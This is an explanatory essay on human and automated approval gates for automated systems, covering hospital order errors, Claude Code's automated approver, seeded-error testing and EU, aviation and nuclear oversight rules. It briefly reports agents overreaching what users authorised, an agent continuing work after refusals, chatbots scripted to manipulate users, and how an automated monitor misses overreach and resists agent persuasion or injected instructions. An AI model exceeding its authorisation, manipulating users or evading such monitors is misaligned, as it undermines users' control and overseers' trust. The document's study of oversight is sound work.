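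The researchers counted an order as a likely error if the clinician cancelled it within ten minutes and then placed it for a different patient within the next ten. When they telephoned clinicians about such cases, 76 per cent were real near misses. The count leaves out wrong orders that nobody noticed, which are the most dangerous ones.

Typing the details is a small burden each time, but it adds up. By the same measure, one large medical centre had 58 wrong-patient orders per 100,000. At that rate, a 41 per cent reduction would prevent about one error in every 4,200 orders. If typing the details took five seconds, clinicians would spend nearly six hours on it for each error prevented. That could be worthwhile for a dangerous drug but not for a routine blood test.

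The benefit was similar in an emergency department, where *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reported a 35 per cent drop in near misses. But that project lasted eight weeks, which is too short to show whether clinicians would still think about the patient after a year of typing initials.

Wrong-patient orders are slips in which the clinician has the right patient in mind, so having to type that patient's details exposes the mismatch. When a machine proposes the action, the operator may have no correct value in mind. If the screen proposes a set point of 4.2 bar and asks the operator to type "4.2", the operator can copy it without thinking. Asking for the pressure on a gauge that the computer did not use would be more useful, because the operator would have to look at independent evidence before approving. The hospital trial did not test that version.

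Designers can also remove some confusion before anyone reaches the gate. One 50-bed neonatal unit stopped giving newborns temporary names such as "Babygirl Jackson" and used the mother's first name instead, as in "Wendysgirl Jackson". The odds of a near-miss wrong-patient order fell by 36 per cent, according to Columbia University, with almost no added burden on the people placing orders. A similar change might have helped the crew at Cali, because the same letter stood for Rozo on their chart and Romeo in their computer.

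### Evidence before argument

Hospitals have also tried showing clinicians a photograph of the patient at the top of the record, with no prompt to answer. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* covered more than 2.5 million orders for 71,851 patients and found significantly fewer wrong-patient orders when the record displayed a photograph. In a children's hospital system, *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) found that photographs were associated with 40 per cent lower odds of retract-and-reorder events, which both studies used as a sign of wrong-patient orders.

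Neither study assigned photographs at random. Staff may be less likely to photograph a patient in an emergency, when errors are also more common, though Rzewnicki and colleagues adjusted for the patient, the clinician and the setting. If the effect is real, photographs reduce errors about as much as typing the patient's details does, without interrupting the clinician. A clinician can recognise a face at a glance, and the photograph does not come from the order it helps to check.

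The equivalent at an approval gate is to show the raw readings first, then the changes the proposal would make, and the written argument only if the operator asks for it. For the chemical plant valve, the screen would start with all three pressure gauges and then show which flows would stop and for how long. It should list every change, including any the operator did not ask for, because pilots in Olson and Sarter's experiment most often missed changes that went beyond what they expected.

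The screen can also give the case against the proposal in a short statement that the operator can check immediately, such as "Gauges B and C do not show the rise." But if a language model writes an objection to every proposal, even the sound ones, the objections may do no more good than the word "Verify" did in Skitka's experiment. The screen should show an objection only when the evidence conflicts.

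Showing more evidence also gives the operator more to read. In Salerno's survey, 42 per cent of practitioners said they sometimes skipped an agent's reasoning or stopped reading it early because of time, fatigue or too much information. The gate should therefore start with the few pieces of evidence that could change the decision.

### Warnings and marks of uncertainty

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared three ways of making people more careful with a language model's advice. Its 400 online participants answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of objects in two pictures. They answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers picked the advice so that it was right on about half the logic questions.

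One group saw plain advice. A second also saw a reminder to verify it, and a third saw the advice with highlighting on words the model had given a low probability. The fourth saw the argument for an answer without the answer itself. The table covers the logic questions on which people initially disagreed with the advice.

| | Plain advice | Reminder to verify | Uncertain words highlighted | Answer left unstated |
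|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused wrong advice | 44% | 56% | 62% | 63% |
| Refused correct advice | 34% | 29% | 48% | 42% |

Highlighting and leaving the answer unstated both clearly increased refusals of wrong advice, but people also tended to refuse more correct advice. Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between refusing wrong advice and accepting correct advice, and no design improved it on the picture questions. The highlighting may have failed to direct people's doubts because a low probability can simply mean that the model had several good wordings to choose from.

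The reminder's success is hard to reconcile with the failure of "Verify". It may have been a chance result on one of two tasks, or the reminder may have worked because participants saw it only four times, in which case its effect would probably wear off at a gate with hundreds of prompts. All three changes also made participants rate the advice as less helpful, and leaving the answer unstated nearly doubled the relative time they spent on the advice for the picture questions.

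On the logic questions, participants' confidence rose more when they had wrongly followed or wrongly ignored the advice than when they had judged it correctly. Asking operators to recheck a decision only when they feel unsure would therefore miss many errors.

### Training with failures

Operators who have never seen an automated aid fail have little reason to expect it to. In a 2008 experiment by Manzey's group, 24 people used an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated plant. Those who had experienced rare failures of the aid during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though the training did not eliminate complacency.

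What people learn seems to depend on which failure they experience. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 people on a similar aid that also raised alarms. Some experienced alarms that failed to sound, while others were only told that failures might occur. Those who experienced missed alarms watched for problems the aid had not announced, so they made fewer omission errors. But they did not check the aid's diagnoses more, and they followed wrong ones as often as before. Training for an approval gate should therefore include wrong proposals as well as dead screens and missing alarms.

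The 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. They cannot eliminate it, but these experiments and Skitka's briefing on the two kinds of error suggest that training can reduce it. This benefit may fade over a run of uneventful shifts.

### Refusing an approach as well as an action

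Refusing a request may not stop a system that can find another route to the same goal. One practitioner in Salerno's study refused several of a coding agent's requests. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and he could not tell whether it was still staying within the limits he had set.

A user who refuses an agent's action often wants the agent to finish the task another way. If it can do so without opening a private file, refusing access to the file should not end the task. But a user who refuses to let an agent read a file of passwords may mean that it should not use any password, wherever it is stored. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

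In a physical plant, the screen could let the operator hold the present setting for ten minutes instead of having to choose between accepting a new set point and running the unit by hand. This would give the operator time to check the new set point, provided that the plant is safe at the present setting.

### A second model as critic

A second AI model can monitor the first and warn the user when something looks wrong. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested this with 150 people who planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot. The researchers had scripted the chatbot to steer them, for example with flattery or by favouring a brand. Some participants received warnings from a separate monitoring model as the steering happened, and others read about such tactics beforehand. Half of each of these groups also had to write a reply before continuing.

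Without any help, people followed 71.7 per cent of the steered recommendations. Warnings during the conversation cut this to 53.7 per cent, and no other version made a significant difference. Requiring people to write a reply as well as showing them the warnings brought no clear benefit. They followed 63.0 per cent of the recommendations, which the researchers could not reliably distinguish from either of the other two figures.

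The warnings worked even though people rarely recognised that they were being steered. When invited to flag manipulative messages, 80 per cent of participants never flagged one. Judging the critic by how many problems users could point out would therefore have missed its benefit.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues measured how often people followed steered advice, which does not show whether the warnings also discouraged them from following good advice. They cite another experiment in which a mistaken monitor turned people away from accurate information. A critic that warns too often would also add to the prompts that operators learn to ignore.

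### An approver that does not read the argument

In Claude Code's auto mode, the second language model decides instead of advising. File reads and other actions that cannot change anything go ahead without a check, as do edits inside the project folder. The model checks most other actions, including shell commands. It first makes a quick decision, which Anthropic tuned to err on the side of blocking. If that decision is to block, the model reconsiders the action step by step before giving a final answer.

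The approver receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes everything the agent has written about those actions, so the agent cannot persuade the approver that they are safe. It also removes the results of the agent's earlier actions, such as web page contents, because these may contain hostile instructions.

When Anthropic also showed the approver the agent's messages and the results, the approver caught fewer of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic thinks this is because a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing. The approver missed the fewest when it saw only the actions, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The test did not involve people, and it added the messages and the results together, so the messages may not explain the whole decline. Still, the finding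 resembles the experiments in which people judged advice no better after reading a fluent explanation.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The figures for harmless actions come from 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff. The figures for overreach come from 52 real cases that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two stages combined could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent. The sample also excludes overreach that nobody noticed. The second stage made the approver usable by removing nearly all the false alarms, but it let through more than twice as many dangerous actions as the first stage alone.

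In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the approver correctly identified the danger but misjudged what the user had authorised. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the approver took this as consent to overwrite the code's shared history, a related action that the user had not agreed to.

When the approver blocks an action, the agent is told why and instructed to find a safer way without working around the refusal. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in.

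Anthropic later gave the approver more facts, such as whether code would go to a public destination and whether a command would discard unsaved work. These changes helped cut the approver's miss rate from 12 to 7 per cent on artificial attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, had used to test it. The approver still does not read the agent's case for an action, but it has more evidence about what the action would do. A human approver would probably benefit from the same change.

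### The argument over replacing human approval

Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team users of Claude Code in August 2026, and announced in October that it would do the same in most of its other apps. The main argument for this is that the automated approver caught far more dangerous commands than paid testers did, and its performance did not decline over a long session. People who tire of prompts often switch them off, so for many users the alternative to an automated approver is no check at all. The agent also works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories on Anthropic's website.

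These figures come from the company selling the product, and testers with nothing at stake are poor substitutes for careful reviewers. Anthropic itself wrote in March that auto mode is a large improvement for people who skip permission checks, but arguably worse for those who review every action carefully. It advised against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure.

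The user is well placed to catch the automated approver's most common mistake, because only the user knows for certain what "clean up" was supposed to cover. The approver has to infer this from a few typed sentences, however well it understands the command.

Some researchers hope to close that gap by learning what each user would allow. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an assistant could share in various situations. Their system then predicted people's other answers with 85.1 per cent accuracy, or 94.4 per cent for high-confidence predictions. It could handle many routine requests and leave the doubtful ones to the user.

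But such a system predicts what a user would choose, even if the choice is unwise. Wu's participants considered hypothetical cases, whereas a record of real approvals includes times when a tired user clicked "allow". Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference. A system trained on those approvals could learn to repeat the user's careless decisions.

Vorwerck's customers divide the work more cautiously. An engineer at Gusto, a software company, uses auto mode for most tasks but checks each action by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he said. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, an engineer reviews comments on colleagues' code before the agent sends them. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. The vendor chose these satisfied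 customers, yet even they kept human approval for actions that are hard to undo and for messages sent on their behalf.

This division could make the remaining approvals more worthwhile. Suppose that ten of 1,000 proposals are wrong, and an automated approver lets 900 through and sends 100 to a person. If those 100 include nine of the ten errors, the person faces one error in about 11 proposals instead of one in 100. The tenth error goes through unseen, so the automated approver must handle only actions whose worst outcome is tolerable. Yan's participants did not refuse more overreach after a model had removed the routine prompts, so the benefit is not guaranteed.

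Evidence from coding does not transfer easily to cockpits and control rooms. A coding agent's user types the request, so an automated approver can compare the action with it. Much of what a plant operator intends depends on a conversation at the start of the shift or on knowing that a crew is working on a pump. An automated approver can check that a set point is within limits, but it cannot account for the crew unless someone has recorded that they are there.

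## How to test a gate, and what the rules require

A company that redesigns its approval gate, or hands some approvals to a second model, needs to know whether the new gate catches more errors than the old one. Often it has only a log of what operators accepted and refused. The log gives the approval rate, but a good gate and a very bad one can have the same rate.

### What an approval rate can hide

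Three numbers describe how a gate performs: the share of proposals that are wrong (*p*, as before), the catch rate (*h*) and the false rejection rate (*f*), which is the share of sound proposals that the gate stops. Wrong proposals that the gate stops make up *p* × *h* of the total, and sound ones that it stops make up (1 − *p*) × *f*. The gate approves everything else, so the approval rate is

*A* = 1 − *p* × *h* − (1 − *p*) × *f*.

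Wrong proposals that get through make up *p* × (1 − *h*) of the total. Their share of the approved proposals is therefore

*p* × (1 − *h*) ÷ *A*.

Anthropic takes Claude Code's 97 per cent approval rate as a sign that many users click through prompts by reflex, but a perfect gate and a careless one could both produce that rate. At the perfect gate, 3 per cent of proposals are wrong and operators refuse exactly those. At the careless gate, 1 per cent are wrong, and operators catch only 13.6 per cent of them (the rate for Anthropic's paid testers) while refusing 3 per cent of the sound proposals.

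| Of 10,000 proposals | Perfect gate | Careless gate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 300 | 100 |
| Wrong and refused | 300 | 14 |
| Sound but refused | 0 | 297 |
| Approved | 9,700 | 9,689 |
| Wrong among the approved | 0 | 86 |

Even if a company knows how often the machine is wrong, it cannot tell from the approval rate whether its gate is effective or careless. If 1 per cent of proposals are wrong, a gate that catches all of them and refuses 2 per cent of the sound ones approves 97 per cent of proposals. The careless gate also approves 97 per cent, but it reduces the share of errors only from 1 per cent to about 0.9 per cent, and its operators refuse about 22 sound proposals for every wrong one they stop.

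Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models sort 1,339 reported AI incidents and found that overreliance has accounted for a sustained share of them over the past decade. But incident reports can't give a catch rate, because nobody files one when an operator refuses a bad proposal. The plant also never carries out what the operator refuses, so there is no outcome to show whether the operator was right. An expert has to review a sample of refused proposals to estimate *f*.

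### Sensitivity and response bias

Operators can raise their catch rate just by refusing more often. Signal detection theory distinguishes this from getting better at telling wrong proposals from sound ones. The theory assumes that wrong proposals look more suspicious to the operator on average, though some look fine and some sound proposals look odd. The operator refuses any proposal that looks more suspicious than a certain threshold. Sensitivity is how much more suspicious wrong proposals look, on average, than sound ones. Response bias is where the operator sets the threshold.

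The usual measure of sensitivity is called *d′* ("d-prime"):

*d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*).

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. An operator who refuses 5 per cent of wrong proposals and 5 per cent of sound ones has a *d′* of zero, as does one who refuses 95 per cent of each.

The careless gate has a *d′* of about 0.8. If its operators became more suspicious without getting better at telling wrong proposals from sound ones, they could catch half the errors, but they would refuse about 22 per cent of the sound proposals. In 10,000 proposals, they would stop 50 wrong ones and more than 2,000 sound ones. To catch half the errors while refusing only 3 per cent of the sound proposals, they would need a *d′* of about 1.9, which would probably require better evidence on the screen.

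These measures change how to interpret the experiment on three ways to make people careful with GPT-4o's advice. On the logic questions, highlighting uncertain words raised *d′* only from about 0.26 to 0.36, so it mostly lowered people's threshold for refusing. With the reminder to verify, *d′* was about 0.70. These figures are rough because they come from group percentages and treat all participants as alike.

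No single threshold suits every gate. Let *q* be the chance that a particular proposal is wrong, given everything the operator can see, and let *R* be the cost of refusing a sound one. Refusing is worthwhile when

*q* × *L* > (1 − *q*) × *R*.

If accepting a wrong proposal is 99 times as bad as refusing a sound one, the operator should refuse any proposal with more than a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. If the two errors are equally bad, the operator should refuse only proposals that are more likely wrong than right. A company that measures only *h* cannot tell whether its operators have a poor threshold or poor sensitivity. Instructions might correct a poor threshold, but they probably won't correct poor sensitivity.

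### When two checks miss the same errors

A second check helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose each check misses one error in ten. If their misses are independent, one error in 100 gets past both, but if they miss exactly the same errors, one in ten does. An engineer who multiplies the two miss rates could therefore underestimate the share of errors that get past both checks by a factor of ten.

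Anthropic's experiment allows a test of this assumption, because the testers and the automated check judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands.

| | Testers stopped it | Testers approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check missed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, but only six of the 116 that the automated check missed. If their successes had been independent of the automated check's, they would have stopped about 16 of those 116 (116 × 143 ÷ 1,053). Chance alone would produce a number as low as six less than once in 100 such experiments, so the testers and the automated check evidently tended to miss the same commands.

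The overlap made little difference here because the testers caught so few commands anyway. If the two checks had failed independently, about 100 commands would have got past both, compared with the 110 that did. The overlap would matter much more with a good second check. A second check should be judged by its catch rate on the errors that get past the first, which for the testers was 5 per cent, compared with 13.6 per cent overall.

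Two checks are less likely to fail together if they use different evidence. At the chemical plant, a second operator who looks at the same failed sensor will make the same mistake as the first, while one who starts with the other two gauges may not. But false rejections from the two checks add up. If one wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of sound proposals and the other 3 per cent, together they may block about 3.4 per cent.

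### Seeding known errors

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to mix real proposals with seeded errors, which are proposals that the company knows are wrong and has made harmless. Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way. Software called threat image projection inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray picture of a passenger's bag. It then shows the screener whether they caught or missed the artificial threat, and records the result.

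In *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005), Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger examined whether such scores can fairly rate individual screeners. They advised pooling results over enough images for a statistical analysis and using a large library that represents the items screeners need to find. They also wanted scores to allow for image difficulty, because a screener could otherwise get a bad score by drawing hard images. For example, a knife seen edge-on under a laptop is much harder to spot than one lying flat.

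An approval gate can work the same way, as it did in Anthropic's experiment. At a plant, the screen could show a false set point that the software blocks from reaching the controller, then show that it was false as soon as the operator answers. Airlines would have to use a simulator, because a false route on a real flight could distract the crew or stay in their minds. Control rooms would also have to use one to test emergencies.

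Obvious planted errors make a gate look more effective than it is. A set point of 900 degrees for a vessel that runs at 90 tests only whether the operator is paying attention, while the system's own errors may come from a stale forecast or a drifting sensor and be harder to notice. Past incidents and approved proposals that experts later judged wrong make better test cases.

Seeding also changes the catch rate it measures, probably for the better. If the machine is wrong once in 10,000 proposals and the company seeds one in 200, about 98 per cent of the errors that operators meet are seeds. In a 2007 follow-up to their work on rare targets, Wolfe and colleagues concluded that rarity shifts people's response bias but not their sensitivity. Several attempts to correct the bias failed, but short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback worked, and people kept a better threshold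 when targets became rare again. The measured catch rate therefore holds only while the seeding continues.

Operators who expect a reprimand for every miss have good reason to refuse anything doubtful, and doing so raises both *h* and *f*. A company should therefore measure both and tell its operators beforehand that some proposals will be false.

### How many seeds a claim needs

Suppose a company wants to claim that its gate catches at least 95 per cent of one kind of error. If the true rate were only 95 per cent, the chance of catching *n* seeds in a row would be 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1 per cent for 58 seeds and 4.9 per cent for 59. So the gate must catch at least 59 seeds in a row before the company can make the claim with 95 per cent confidence. If the gate misses one seed, the company needs 93 trials in total, with no other misses.

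| Claimed catch rate, with 95% confidence | Seeds needed with no misses | With one miss |
|---|---|---|
| At least 80% | 14 | 22 |
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 |

This test is demanding because even a gate that catches 99 per cent of errors would miss at least one of 59 seeded errors nearly half the time. An operator who gets one seeded error per shift would need about three months to review 59. Testing 59 operators once each is quicker, but the average can hide a few who approve everything.

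The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the errors the claim is about. Catching a mistyped pressure 59 times doesn't show that an operator would notice a route through a storm. A poor gate is much easier to recognise, since missing three of the first five seeded errors is enough evidence for most purposes.

### Testing the justification

When a gate displays written justifications, seeding it with errors measures the combined effect of the proposal, the evidence and the justification. To isolate the effect of the justification, the company has to randomly assign operators to see the same wrong proposal with or without it. Each operator should see a given proposal only once.

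For the chemical plant, the testers could feed a false reading from one sensor into the language model and let it produce both the proposal to close the valve and the argument for it. This is better than writing an argument by hand because the text will have the model's usual faults. Both groups of operators would see the same three gauges, but only one group would see the argument. If that group approves the closure more often, the argument is harmful in this case.

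The test needs sound proposals as well as flawed ones, because a justification that makes operators accept more of both lowers *f* as well as *h*. Comparing *d′* with and without the justification shows whether it helps operators tell sound proposals from flawed ones.

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60 to 50 per cent, a company needs nearly 400 answers to wrong proposals for each version it tests. With two versions and 20 operators, that is about 40 wrong proposals per operator, and somewhat more in practice because one person's answers tend to be similar. Most of the experiments with pilots and controllers had fewer than 50 participants, so they could easily have missed a harmful effect of this size.

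Catches can also be hard to count because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, a language model's output can be partly correct. If a plan has nine good steps and one that deletes the backups, an operator who changes one of the good steps and approves the rest has not caught the error, so testers need to decide in advance what counts as a catch.

### What the EU's AI Act asks for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include some used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain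 aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

Article 14 doesn't specify a catch rate or how to measure one. Article 15 requires the provider to declare how accurate the AI system is, but no comparable requirement covers the people who oversee it. Awareness of overreliance is also a weak safeguard, as Skitka's forewarned students showed.

For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, Article 14 does require a specific check. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for law enforcement and border control where this is legally considered disproportionate. Requiring separate checks is sensible, because a second person helped little when Skitka's students shared a screen. But two people who compare the same pair of blurred photographs may still make the same mistake.

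These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but shortly before then the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because the technical standards were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's summary, *Artificial intelligence*. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

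The 2026 regulation also narrowed the term "safety component", which helps decide whether a system is high-risk. According to its preamble, a system that serves only to optimise performance does not perform a safety function. An optimiser that recommends set points to save energy might therefore fall outside Article 14, unless its failure would endanger people or property. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not stop a system from being high-risk, so adding an approval gate would not change its classification.

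*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check that a company complies. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer knows about overtrust, has had training and has a stop button. Or researchers could have the overseers supervise the system for a set time and record how many wrong outputs the overseers detect and correctly override.

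A checklist is cheap, but a company can satisfy every item and still have a gate that catches almost nothing. Testing takes money and people who know how to run experiments, and the results may not carry over to another workplace. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test, for example whether to do so after each system update or staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two by testing where the checklist leaves doubt. They warn that without concrete standards, small companies cannot know whether they comply, and that almost any arrangement could pass because a company can always argue afterwards that its oversight was the best possible.

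The European Commission says in its non-binding *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) that it will issue more guidance on meeting the high-risk requirements. It would be useful for that guidance to describe a seeded-error test with a stated sample size, which would cost less than a full experiment and be much harder to pass with paperwork alone.

### Cockpits and nuclear control rooms

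Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft. Under the 2026 regulation, EU lawmakers must instead take the AI Act's requirements into account when they write aviation rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began in November 2025 by proposing detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September the agency had not published its responses, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal is to adapt the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

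In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that having a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggested that regulators ask whether a person can realistically perform the role they expect in normal and abnormal operations. That is the right question, but the paper gives no number that regulators could use to answer it. EASA does ask for evidence that the AI itself works, including in unusual conditions.

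One passage of the paper could create a loophole. EASA writes that an AI tool used by an approved aviation organisation may not need qualification (a formal demonstration that the tool is dependable) if someone fully and independently verifies its output. A company might argue that its staff meet this condition by approving every output. Approval should count as verification only if the company has measured how well its staff catch errors, and if the staff use evidence that the tool did not supply.

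Aircraft rules already cover part of this subject. The FAA adopted section 25.1302 of the US airworthiness standards in 2013, and Europe has a close equivalent. The section applies to equipment that the crew uses on the flight deck. The manufacturer must show that trained pilots can safely perform all the tasks the equipment is for. The equipment must behave predictably and unambiguously, allow pilots to intervene and, as far as practicable, help them manage the errors reasonably expected in service.

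The deleted altitude restrictions in Olson's example fit badly with a rule that requires predictable behaviour. Manufacturers can support their case for compliance with design descriptions, analysis, pilot evaluations and formal tests, and regulators generally expect more evidence for new or complex designs. But the rule does not set a minimum share of wrong proposals that pilots must catch.

US guidance for nuclear control rooms goes furthest towards measuring performance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff use its *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711, 2012) to review a plant's design. One step, called integrated system validation, has trained crews work through normal operation, accidents and equipment failures in a realistic simulator. The applicant sets pass criteria in advance, and observers record what happens to the plant, whether the crew completes its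 tasks, and the crew's workload and awareness of the situation.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Tests with operators | Required catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Law, not yet applicable | Not expressly required | None |
| EASA's AI proposals | Draft | Regulators should ask whether the human role is realistic | None in EASA's conference paper |
| Flight-deck rule 25.1302 | In force | One of several accepted kinds of evidence | None |
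| Nuclear guidance, NUREG-0711 | In use as guidance for reviewers | Crews in a simulator | None, but the applicant sets pass criteria |

Even the nuclear validation may not measure a gate's catch rate, because a crew can bring the plant safely through an accident without ever receiving a wrong proposal from a computer-based procedure. Reviewers could ask applicants to include wrong proposals, which would fit easily into a method that already includes failed equipment.

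### Who gets the blame

Several scholars think that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. The policies then create a false sense of security, so agencies adopt faulty algorithms more readily, and both the agencies and their suppliers can avoid responsibility for the results.

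The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, she argues, the nearest operator can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Three Mile Island, with its misleading valve lamp. Her description would also fit the Patriot officer whom an Army board wanted to reprimand.

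In the law review article *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) describe how lawmakers get into this position. They call it the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers see a weakness in an algorithm and add a person to make up for it, as if the combination would have the strengths of both. But the combination has problems that neither has alone, such as overreliance. Crootof and colleagues take no side on whether a person or an algorithm should decide. They want lawmakers to say whether the person is there to correct errors, take responsibility or merely slow the process down, and then to regulate the whole system. They cite the regulation of nuclear reactors as a good example and the 2021 draft of the AI Act as a bad one.

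In the AI Act's defense, Article 14 places its main duty on the provider, who must build a system that people can effectively oversee. If the screen hides the evidence, the provider is at fault, not the person who pressed "accept". Oversight is also one of several requirements, and the Act directs it particularly at risks that remain despite the others, such as those on data quality and accuracy. Naming a responsible person can also protect that person, because an operator with legal authority to refuse can more easily resist a manager who wants the plant restarted.

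This reply may be weaker in court than it is on paper. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that if the system causes harm, it will matter how closely the overseer followed the provider's instructions. A provider could write "verify all outputs before approval" in the manual and point to that line afterwards. Some providers already describe their products in similar terms. Ryan reports that Kairós Aeroespacial, whose cockpit assistant reached the final of an EASA competition in September 2026, says "the pilot remains the decision-maker". This makes the pilot responsible for the decision but doesn't give the pilot a better way to make it.

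The two sides are closer on remedies than on blame. Green wants agencies to produce empirical evidence that their proposed oversight works, and to submit it to public review, before they adopt an algorithm. A measured catch rate is such evidence, and it also changes who can fairly be blamed. If a company's own test found that operators stop 14 per cent of dangerous commands, the company could hardly claim surprise when an operator approves one. This gives companies some incentive not to run the test unless a rule requires it.
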